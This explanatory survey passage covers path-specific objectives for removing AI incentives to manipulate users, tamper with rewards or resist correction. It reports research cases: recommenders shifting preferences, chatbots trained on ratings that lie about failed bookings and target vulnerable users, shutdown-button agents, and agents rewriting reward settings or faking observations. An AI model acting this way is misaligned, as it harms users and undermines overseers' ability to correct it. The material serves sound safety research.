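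Proposition 1 in their paper states this result and adds that the copied graph allows no instrumental control incentive on Z. The graphical test from the previous section rules out the incentive, whatever the equations are, because the graph has no directed path from the action to Z. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective is optimal for ordinary reward in the copied graph, so it has no such incentive either.

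This works only if the substituted Z does not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Suppose a company estimates what a user's opinions would have been from the links they click after seeing the recommended posts. The posts affect the clicks, which affect the estimate and therefore the score, so the agent can again gain by influencing the user. In the extreme case, the company substitutes the Z that the action actually produces, and the score becomes U(a, Z(a)), the ordinary reward. Farquhar and colleagues also want the substituted Z to be independent of the agent's current policy. Otherwise the training objective would change as the agent learned, and the standard proofs that training converges would not apply.

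When actions have consequences beyond one step, designers cannot determine the score from experiments alone. The next S would need two values in the same run, the one resulting from the agent's action for its effect on later rewards and the one resulting from the default action for its effect on later values of Z. Designers therefore have to calculate the score in a simulator or make further assumptions.

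### Choosing the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines for supplying Z.

| Baseline | Z used in the score | What the designer needs | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | what Z would become under a trusted default policy | a good simulator of the whole system | the simulator is wrong, or the default policy itself harms Z |
| State baseline | what Z would become under a simple rule | knowledge of how Z usually changes | this case is unusual |
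| Fixed state | Z as it is now | a record of the current Z | Z would have changed a lot anyway |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled because it directly uses what the definition requires, the value Z would have had if the agent had behaved differently. How well this works depends on the default policy. If a recommender's default is to show whatever is most popular, and popular posts make people angry, the score is calculated as if the user were angry. The recommender will then choose posts that suit angry people, even for users who are calm.

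A state baseline avoids simulating the agent's behaviour, but a rule that opinions drift slowly might work in most months and fail just before an election. Fixing the state is simpler still. This is reasonable for a single conversation but doubtful for a recommender that plans over years, because people's tastes change on their own. All these baselines also require measuring Z, which is hard when Z is what someone believes.

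A poor baseline does not restore the agent's incentive to influence Z, as long as the substituted value doesn't depend on the agent's action. But the agent will choose actions that suit circumstances that don't exist, and some of those actions may be harmful.

The designer must also predict rewards for combinations of variables that may never occur together. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe an imaginary mobile game whose software picks each new player's opponent and is rewarded when the player buys an expensive weapon. A longsword and a flashy, more expensive mace are equally good. A player who loses to someone with a mace comes to overrate maces, but also learns how to fight with one. If the designer treats the player's ranking of the weapons as delicate, the software must predict what someone would buy if they had learned to use a mace but still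 ranked the weapons equally.

No such player appears in the data, because ranking and skill always change together. A model that predicts purchases from skill therefore fits the data as well as one that predicts them from ranking. If training produces the skill-based model, substituting the old ranking makes no difference, and the software keeps choosing opponents with maces. Protecting the player's skill too, as one response in the discussion of this example proposed, would work here, but each additional protected variable leaves the software fewer ways to earn its reward.

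### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice-cream cone. The long path is always open, but the ice cream melts on the way, so the reward is only 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person blocks it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the short path. The person's position is the delicate state.

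An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. For the path-specific agent, Farquhar and colleagues calculate every score from a fixed state in which the person stays on the short path, where they are now. Barging and then taking the short path scores 0, because the path is still blocked in the calculation. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it.

The agent gains nothing by barging, but the objective doesn't penalize barging either. With these payoffs, barging and then taking the long path would score 1, the same as taking the long path at once. Discounting later rewards slightly would break the tie, because barging wastes a step. Without a discount, a designer would need another way to break it, since an agent that barged would find the person in the river at the next step and take the short path after all.

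Farquhar and colleagues also test an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. The last column of the table subtracts 11 for barging, to reflect the designer's true view of it. None of the agents has access to this number.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward with barging penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
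| Path-specific | takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, sometimes random | takes the long path, or the short path after an accidental push | 1.43 | 0.9 |

After an accidental push, the agent makes a new decision with the person now in the river. The fixed state is therefore "river", which gives the short path a score of 10 and the long path a score of 1. The objective removes gains from any further influence on the person's position, but the agent still responds to where the person is. This does not teach it to push people, because the score for the push is calculated as if the person would stay on the path. Taking the long path afterwards would reduce the reward from 10 to 1 without undoing the push or changing the penalty of 11.

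Farquhar and colleagues say that in many cases this flexibility is what designers want. But protecting a variable in this way removes the incentive to repair damage as well as the incentive to cause it. If we add an action to the example that pulls the person out of the river, a path-specific agent would have no reason to take it, because the agent gives no weight to any effect on the person's position.

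The same example shows how much the agent's behavior depends on the default action. Suppose a careless designer chooses barging as the default. The score is now calculated as if the person will be in the river at the next step, whatever the agent does. Barging and then taking the short path scores 10, and so does trying the blocked path once, which does nothing, and then taking it at the next step. Both score higher than the long path. The agent may therefore push the person into the river, or it may stand in front of them indefinitely, because at each step the score is calculated as if the path will be clear at the next one.

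### An earlier version with a shutdown button

Farquhar and colleagues name Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, as a precursor. Taylor credits the idea to Chris Olah and helped to formalise it. Let A be the agent's action, B the variable whose influence the agent should ignore, and C the outcome, which has utility U(C). Let d and d′ be probability distributions over actions. The score is

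v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)), C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

B responds to an action drawn from a distribution d, while everything else responds to a separate action drawn from a distribution d′. d is optimal if, with B still responding to d, no d′ scores higher than d itself. The agent's own behaviour is therefore the baseline. Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that an optimal d always exists.

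In Taylor's example, an agent makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. The agent should shut down once a human presses the button, so utility depends on whether the button has been pressed and on the number of paperclips.

| Action | Button after this action | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | not pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 5 | 0 |
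| Make 10 paperclips | pressed, by a human | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | not pressed | 0 | 9 |

No single action is optimal by this standard. If the agent always makes 10 paperclips, a human presses the button, and shutting down at once would have been better, taking the pressed button as given. If the agent always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and making paperclips would have been better. The solution is to mix the two actions. With these numbers, the agent should choose each half the time, which gives the button a 50% chance of being pressed. Each action then scores 5, while pressing the button scores 2.5 and destroying it scores 4.5, so the agent leaves the button alone, as Taylor intended.

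But the agent's real utility is always 0. When it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and it has made no paperclips. When it makes paperclips, a human presses the button and the paperclips add no utility. The average score of 5 comes from combinations of action and button state that never happen.

Farquhar and colleagues' separate default removes the circularity. If the default is to shut down at once, the agent is scored as if nobody presses the button, so it makes 10 paperclips. If the default is to make 10 paperclips, the agent is scored as if someone does press it, so it shuts down at once. The agent doesn't tamper with the button in either case, but the designer's choice of default determines whether it works or shuts down. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, written in reply to Taylor, proposes making B artificially independent of the action. This requires the same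 choice, because the designer must assume which actions determine B.

The two methods also differ in what the agent can learn from events. In the discussion of Taylor's post, a commenter describes an agent that sees a coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone presses a button if and only if the coin lands heads. Paperclips are valuable if the button is pressed and staples are valuable if it isn't, so the agent should base its choice on the coin. Under Taylor's rule, it ignores the coin and always makes whichever object is worth more on average, because the score uses a button state drawn independently of what the agent has seen. Another participant replies that this is the intended result, since the coin matters only through the button. But a useful agent should notice signs that people are about to shut it down, even though it must not try to influence their decision.

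Farquhar and colleagues' definition handles this case better. It uses the same random terms for the default action and the action under consideration, so a coin that has landed heads stays heads in both. The agent sees heads, predicts that someone will press the button and makes a paperclip. Their definition also applies over many steps, which Taylor had found difficult. In a ten-step version of the paperclip game, Taylor looked for a self-consistent rule that would stop the agent making more paperclips after someone had pressed the button, but found none.

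### Penalties and better rewards

A designer could instead penalise the agent for changing Z. In the ice-cream example, barging and taking the short path earns 10 minus the penalty, so the long path is better only if the penalty exceeds 9. The designer therefore has to know roughly how much the agent could gain by changing Z, whereas a path-specific objective removes the gain whatever its size.

Penalties also create the incentive Carey pointed out, to hold Z near its baseline. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* (2023), warn that a recommender might therefore keep users from developing new interests. They write that impact measures make an agent try not to influence something, while path-specific objectives give it no incentive to influence that thing.

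A penalty has the advantage of discouraging side effects as well as deliberate influence. Ward and colleagues accept that path-specific objectives do not help against echo chambers, which can form without anyone intending them. Combining the two methods would restore some of the incentives that the path-specific objective removes. If Z is unstable, the designer may have to accept some incentive to control it in exchange for limits on side effects.

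Writing a better reward is more direct than using a path-specific objective. A designer who sees the agent push a person into a river can add a penalty for pushing people, and in that simple setting the penalty works. Specifying which changes in a user's political views are good is much harder. Ward and colleagues consider giving human raters an AI helper that points out manipulation. This may improve the raters' feedback, but the agent can still gain by influencing their preferences, and now also by deceiving the helper. A path-specific objective does not require the designer to rank people's views, but the designer must still decide which parts of the world are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Designers can combine the two approaches by writing the reward for S carefully and removing the incentive to control Z.

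*MONA*, which replaces later rewards with an overseer's approval, doesn't require a list of delicate variables, but the agent cannot learn good long-term plans whose value its overseer doesn't see. *MONA* gives the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program, that looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. Training with MONA would make such a move very hard to discover. A path-specific objective still rewards long-term plans that work through S, so it is the less restrictive choice when the designer can say what needs protecting.

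Sometimes the designer wants to protect a variable from only some kinds of influence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a human overseer who becomes less inclined to override an agent. This could be because the overseer has correctly observed that the agent behaves well, or because the agent has degraded the information the overseer receives. In both cases the agent's influence passes through what the overseer observes, so the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive cannot distinguish them. *The Veto Variable* presents path-specific objectives as a way to exclude the unwanted path. But if the designer treats everything the overseer observes as delicate, the agent gains nothing from either deceiving or informing the overseer. To keep the incentive to inform, the designer would have to divide the overseer's information into accurate and misleading parts, which requires much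 of the judgement that makes a good reward hard to write.

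## Removing the incentive to change people's preferences

A designer who uses a path-specific objective to protect a user's preferences has to know what those preferences would have been without the recommender's influence. This is harder than in the ice-cream example, in which anyone could see where the person was standing.

### Scoring posts by an earlier opinion

Everitt and colleagues propose that a company train a separate model of a user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. This is the fixed-state baseline from the previous section. The recommender gets no extra reward for changing the user's preferences, but it still has an incentive to find posts the user will like.

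A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* gives a numerical example of the effect. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a user who ignores a suggestion leaves. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes fond of pandas and clicks on every later panda post. Five cat posts get an average of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.97 clicks, while five panda posts average 0.4 × 5 = 2. If the user's opinion of pandas is frozen, each panda post has only a 40% chance of a click and five average 0.66 clicks, so a recommender trained on the frozen opinion shows cats.

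The frozen model has to predict what the original user would click, and ordinary click records may not reveal this. If people in the records saw panda posts one after another, the records will contain a high click rate for pandas, and the model will treat a fondness the site created as one users already had. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the site offered it alone. The commenter thinks learning from one post per user would work, but would leave so little data that recommendations might become much worse. Companies also fill gaps in one user's record with data from similar users, which makes it even harder to separate original opinions from influenced ones.

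Carey replaces the frozen opinion with the one the user would hold after viewing inert content, meaning posts that don't change preferences. The recommender is rewarded for the clicks its own posts would get from that user. In principle this can allow for changes of mind that would have happened anyway, which a frozen model misses. But nobody can observe these clicks, because the real user clicks based on their real opinions. Carey argues that gradual changes in behaviour over a long series of interactions can reveal the opinions behind them, given some assumptions about how people choose.

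### Inferring preferences from clicks

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, state and test such assumptions. They start from ordinary records of what a recommender showed and what users chose. They assume that a user is more likely to pick an item the better it matches their current preferences and the more common it is among the items on offer. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with the assumption about how users choose, predict the user's next choice.

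The same network can forecast the effect of a new recommender before anyone uses it. The network estimates a user's preferences, the rule simulates a choice from the new recommender's list, and that choice joins the history for the next round. Repeating this many times shows how the new recommender would change people's preferences.

Judging whether a preference shift is unwanted requires a baseline. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use how someone's preferences would develop if they could see and digest all the available content themselves. Since nobody can do that, they use how the person's preferences would change with a recommender that shows random items, and call these changes natural preference shifts.

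The experiments used simulated users because true preferences could be known only in simulation. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users near 80 and 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those directions. After training on 7,500 histories of ten steps each, the network estimated preferences about as well as a calculation given a complete description of how the simulated users changed.

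Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders with and without a penalty for unwanted shifts. Ordinary training rewards a recommender when the items users choose match their preferences at the time. Penalised training gives equal weight to how well the same items match users' initial preferences and their natural ones. The short-sighted recommenders in the table were trained for immediate reward, and the long-term ones for reward over the whole interaction.

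| Recommender | Match with actual preferences | Match with initial preferences | Match with natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, ordinary | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, ordinary | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing users into one region of the circle. Under their original preferences, the items they chose there would have been worth nothing to them. The penalised version got about 30% less engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this "slightly lower", but a company that depends on advertising would probably not consider that loss slight.

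These recommenders trained on the true simulated users, which a real company could not do. Training the penalised long-term recommender on the learned model worked almost as well, with a total of 15.52 across the three measures compared with 16.05. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated a total of 7.17 for an ordinary long-term recommender trained in the same way, when the true figure was 3.36. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but they made the manipulative one look about twice as good as it was.

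The penalised objective resembles a path-specific one, but it uses the old preferences only to value the chosen items. Users still choose those items with their new preferences, so the recommender can raise its score by keeping people close to their old preferences. This is the drawback of penalties described earlier. A path-specific objective would remove this incentive by using the substituted preferences both to predict the choice and to value it. The estimate of natural preferences is more useful for path-specific training, because it could supply the baseline.

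This approach depends on the rule that links choices to preferences. Carroll and colleagues tested a wrong rule and found that the estimates held up fairly well, and that poor predictions of users' choices gave some warning of the mistake. But real people's preferences also change because of what they come to believe about the world, and the simulation leaves this out. The researchers also built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they point out that this won't be true in every setting.

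### Short-sighted systems that learn to invest

Rewarding a recommender only for the next click, a seemingly simpler way to ensure that it gains nothing by cultivating its users, can fail because of other parts of the training process, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes, such as when a news site affects what its readers like or which readers stay. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

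Population-based training was the method that revealed hidden incentives. It trains many copies of a system at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to the settings that control how the copies learn.

In the clearest test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner trained only on immediate reward should therefore never cooperate, and without population-based training the learners almost never did. With population-based training they often cooperated, especially in large populations, because selection favoured copies whose past cooperation had raised their rewards.

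Another learning method failed without selection between copies. Krueger and colleagues set a Q-learner to count only immediate rewards, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its current move was usually the same as its last one, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated before. It therefore attributed that reward to its current move.

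Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so when a learner gives up reward now, the later benefit goes to whichever learner comes next. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most of the small tests, though cooperation still reached 20% when ten learners went through selection at every step.

Context swapping did not work in their simulation of a news site. Each type of user in the simulation has some interest in each type of article and a level of loyalty that determines how often they visit. Showing users an article always increases their interest in its topic, while their loyalty rises or falls depending on how much they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the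 whole audience. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused extra drift only among those that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive.

### A path-specific test on the same users

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in this simulation, using 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments. They ran 2,000 training steps, with selection every ten steps, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate and loyalty as robust because they held that a site may earn loyalty through good service but should not set out to change what people like.

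The path-specific objective changed the score used to decide which recommenders to copy. In a hypothetical example, one type of user clicks on 30% of political articles at first and 60% after a recommender has shown them many. Under the ordinary score, the recommender gets credit for the 60% rate. If the score instead uses the users' initial interests, the recommender gets credit for only 30%, so it has no advantage over an equally accurate one that left those interests alone.

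Farquhar and colleagues tried all three kinds of baseline. The fixed state used each user type's starting interests. The policy baseline simulated how interests would have developed if the recommender had picked articles at random. The state baseline followed a simple rule that made each user type's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step.

All three reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline doing marginally better than the others. Accuracy hardly changed, and loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping produced less drift at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and the drift larger. Farquhar and colleagues explain that context swapping eventually returns a learner to earlier environments, so it can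 still benefit somewhat from its past influence. The environments also become less alike over time instead of starting each decision from the same point.

The small loss is encouraging, but the simulation contained every user's interests as exact numbers, along with the equations that changed them, and no real site has this information. A company would have to use estimates like the ones Carroll and colleagues produced, including their errors. The experiment also couldn't show whether users were better off, because Farquhar and colleagues had no account of which interests would have been good for them.

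### Drift without an incentive

Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' interests in this simulation, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Their interests changed faster when they saw the same topic repeatedly, which is what happens when a recommender predicts well. A path-specific recommender that predicts well therefore still narrows users' interests, although it has no incentive to do so. Users' interests are not stable here, in the sense introduced earlier, so removing the incentive does not make the recommender safe.

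Choosing posts differently may not help if the available posts are the problem. The commenter with the panda example points out that if all of a site's posts change people's opinions, the site will change opinions whichever posts it chooses.

Side effects can also push people in the same direction as deliberate manipulation would, as in Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game, described earlier. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, they argue more generally that because manipulative actions bring high rewards before the redesign, the other typical effects of those actions are also correlated with high rewards. Substituting the old opinion weakens this correlation but usually does not remove it. In a recommender, for example, provocative posts might leave behind a habit of checking the site late at night. If the click model has learned that late-night users click more, provocative posts will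 still score well after the designer substitutes the user's old opinions.

More varied data would help separate the opinion from the habit, but the people who supply it may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is more powerful and buys the mace because it looks good. The software would then use this artist's purchases to plan for every player. Similarly, people who read provocative posts for months without changing their opinions are probably a poor guide to how most readers would behave if their opinions didn't change.

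In the discussion that followed, researchers on causal influence diagrams accepted that an agent can influence a variable without having an incentive to control it. They had already renamed their concept from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. A reply objected that the danger was greater than this implied, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Users would not notice the difference between this behavior and deliberate manipulation, but it matters to designers because the remedies differ. If an overlooked arrow from opinion to reward has restored the incentive, designers need to correct the objective. If a habit is acting as a proxy for the opinion, they need a better click model or a longer list of protected variables.

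### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Language models raise the same problem when companies train them on user ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, received thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and learned to produce more of what they liked. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

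Whether a path-specific objective could help depends on how the chatbot gained approval, which differed across the four settings that Williams and colleagues tested. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions, and they did not test it.

| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | Would protecting the user's preferences remove the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | encourage harmful wishes the user had already expressed | no |
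| Political questions | agree with the user's views, however extreme | no |
| Advice on a risky choice | leave out the drawbacks, so that the user would go ahead | yes, if the user's inclination to go ahead is protected |
| Booking a trip | claim that a failed booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip | only for talking the user out of it |

In the first two settings, the user already wants encouragement or agreement and rewards the chatbot for providing it. The reply raises the rating directly, so the chatbot doesn't need to change the user's preferences. Scoring the reply with the user's original preferences would give the same high rating. Preventing this kind of flattery requires a better reward, such as one that doesn't depend on the user's immediate approval.

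Giving advice on a risky choice is closer to the recommender. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they had a good experience and so rated the rest of the conversation more highly. A designer could calculate the rating as if the user's inclination to smoke had stayed the same, and the chatbot would then gain nothing by hiding the risks. The false booking is different because the lie works by changing what the user believes. To remove the gain from lying, the designer would have to treat the user's belief about the booking as delicate too, perhaps by using the belief they would have after an honest reply.

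Williams and colleagues admit that the smoking example is unrealistic, since most people would not reward a chatbot for leading them into harm, but they argue that a small minority who do is enough to make a chatbot manipulative. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting were easy to exploit, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little difference between the manipulative models and the original one.

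They tried two remedies, neither of them path-specific. Mixing safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could make a company overconfident. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Both methods leave the chatbot with an incentive to influence its users. A path-specific objective would remove part of that incentive, but the designer would need to predict the rating each user would have given if the conversation had not influenced them, which is much harder than estimating a simulated user's position on a circle.

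Path-specific objectives would still be needed if conversations were kept short. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that people read a reply before they rate it, so even a single reply can change their mood or preferences in time to affect the rating. In 2023 they left it to future work to find out how much these objectives reduce manipulation in practice.

A language model can also pursue a harmful strategy after training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes feedback loops in which a model's outputs change the world and the changed world affects its later outputs. Through these loops, a deployed model can optimise a goal in ways that have harmful side effects. A path-specific objective used in training does not directly prevent this, because the model is responding to results it sees after training.

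### Which version of the person should count?

The designer's choice of baseline also determines which version of the user's preferences the recommender should serve. Initial preferences are the easiest to define, but they go out of date. Updating them regularly solves this problem, but if the recommender has made someone's politics more extreme as a side effect, it will then serve the more extreme views.

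Natural preferences avoid both problems to some extent, because they allow people to change but leave out the recommender's influence. But random content isn't neutral, because someone decided which posts the site would carry. Carroll and colleagues began with the ideal of a person who can see everything and controls how their own preferences develop. That ideal is a more attractive account of what someone really wants, but nobody can collect data for it. Their penalised objective adds up the scores for actual, initial and natural preferences instead of choosing one. Giving all three equal weight is convenient, but a designer would still have to explain why a user's initial preferences should count as much as their current ones.

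With an outdated baseline, a path-specific objective leads to poor suggestions. Unlike a penalty, however, it does not reward the recommender for keeping people's preferences as they were. Krueger and colleagues want people to be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

Poor suggestions can still do harm. Suppose someone who used to gamble has stopped. A recommender that uses their old preferences as its baseline will keep showing them betting posts, since they would have clicked on those posts before. Switching to their current preferences may not help if they still find the posts hard to resist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that what they call preferences describes people's moment-to-moment behaviour, not what they want in the long term. To protect this person's decision to stop, the designer would need to know about it, and the person's clicks may never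 reveal it.

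## Removing the incentive to influence the reward signal

A recommender can raise its score by changing its users because their clicks are part of the process that produces its reward. An agent may also be able to change other parts of that process, such as the program that calculates the reward or the sensors that supply its data. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It differs from exploiting a badly written rule. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each load of dirt it collects would be exploiting the rule if it tipped the dirt out and collected it again, but it would be tampering if it rewrote its points counter.

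### Where an agent can tamper

An agent can tamper with its reward function, the feedback that trains this function, or the function's inputs. The reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular series of moves, and a capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

When people train or update the reward function, it depends on their feedback. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which always gives it the maximum reward. They treat this as a form of reward function tampering because it changes the function itself. An agent can instead tamper with the inputs, giving the unchanged function false information. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver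 that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

Everitt and colleagues compare remedies in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds. One setting determines whether each rock in the goal area adds or subtracts a point, and another does the same for diamonds. At first, the settings mistakenly reward rocks instead of diamonds. The user corrects them if the agent passes by, but the agent can also flip either setting by standing on a particular tile. An ordinary agent makes both settings positive and collects both rocks and diamonds.

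S_t denotes the positions of the objects at step t and Θ_t denotes the settings at that step, so the reward is R(S_t; Θ_t). An action can affect later rewards through the objects or the settings, but the designer wants the agent to gain reward only through the objects. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will stop a sufficiently capable agent from tampering with its reward process, so they look for ways to remove the incentive to tamper.

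### Judging future states by the current reward function

One remedy is for the agent to evaluate all future states with its current reward function. At step k, it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), rather than R(S_t; Θ_t), over future steps t. This removes the arrow from future settings to future rewards. It works like a path-specific objective in which the settings are the delicate state and their present value is the baseline. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite their own code.

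Another path through the settings remains, because future settings will guide the agent's future actions, and those actions will affect the objects. An agent that takes this into account gains by keeping its settings as they are. In the grid, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. The remedy replaces an incentive to change the settings with an incentive to preserve them, even though they are wrong.

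The designer removes this incentive too by cutting the arrow from future settings to future actions. The agent then plans as if it would follow its current settings at every later step, although it will follow whatever settings it has by then. It therefore has no reason to flip the settings or avoid the user. In the grid, it passes the user on its way, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

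However, this agent does not seek correction. If the user stood in a distant corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. It also has no reason to protect its settings from accidents, and it may move rocks into the goal area and then remove them after a correction. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two versions depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. For most systems still under development, being able to correct mistakes seems more important.

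Both versions assume that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the settings, an agent might gain by changing them to show that it was willing to cooperate. The designer would then also have to consider this path from the settings to future states.

### Learning what people want without steering the answer

An agent that anticipates corrections could avoid work it would later have to undo, but if it expects people to teach it a reward function, it may try to influence what they teach. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a reward written on a note in an envelope. If someone will write the note in an hour, the agent can write its own, but if the note was written an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it says. The designer can also define the reward as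 whatever someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on. The agent could still put its own note in the envelope, but this would not change what that person would have written.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. Let h be the history of the agent's actions and observations, μ a possible environment and R a possible reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if, for some fixed rule P(R | μ),

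P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all environments. The agent's actions affect h, and therefore how much it learns about its environment. They do not affect P(R | μ), the rule that connects each environment with a reward function.

A weaker condition is that the agent cannot change the reward function it will learn on average. Armstrong and colleagues call this unriggable, and use a chess game to show why it may not be enough. A coin toss determines whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the average reward function stays the same. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

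In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, an agent plays a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and collecting a stethoscope earns 1 if medicine is. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two. The ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, its score is the average of the two reward functions. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received under a default policy of going straight to the mother. The researchers treat the mother's answer as correct.

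| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother says banker, father says doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| both say doctor | asks neither and takes the money | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| each answer equally likely, independently | asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | asks the mother and follows her answer | 5.0 |

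In the first row, the ordinary agent asks a question whose answer it can already predict, because its reward function is set only when it hears the answer. Going straight to the money would have been better for either career. In the second row, the agent avoids asking because the answer "doctor" would reduce its score. It asks neither parent and scores 4.9, although its true reward is negative. In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is closer.

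The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because its default policy consults the parent the researchers declared correct. The pointless trip and the refusal to ask are stronger evidence, since they don't depend on which parent is right.

The counterfactual method cuts the arrow from the agent's actual behaviour to the reward function and uses the reward function that a default policy would have produced. Everitt and colleagues also consider direct learning, in which the agent treats what the user wants as a hidden fact and feedback as evidence about it. No arrow runs from the agent's actions to that fact. In the grid, this agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's feedback is trustworthy.

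Either agent may still have an incentive to obtain information, which is usually welcome but could include forcefully interrogating the user. Direct learning also requires the designer to supply a rule for how feedback depends on what the user wants. The agent can't learn this rule from data, because it never observes the user's wishes directly. If the rule doesn't account for tampering, the agent may misread feedback it has corrupted.

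The counterfactual method avoids this problem but can ignore a genuine correction. If the agent's actions lead a user to change their mind, and the user would not have changed it under the default policy, the agent has no reason to follow the new instruction. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance. This is a serious drawback, since people use feedback partly because they can't specify everything in advance.

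Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent learns a reward function it cannot influence, but plans as if the learning process would never change. It therefore has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process. If the agent starts to ignore sensible corrections under the counterfactual method, the user can switch to the simpler method of judging future states by the current reward function.

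### Preventing gains from false observations

These remedies do not stop an agent from feeding false observations to an unchanged reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only nearby tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area, the agent gets more reward by covering its view with fakes.

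The designer could give the reward function the full history of the agent's actions and observations, so that the function withholds the reward once the agent visits the tile that creates fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably performs the task, because the function can reward exactly the actions that follow this rule. But a designer who already knew such a rule could program the agent to follow it.

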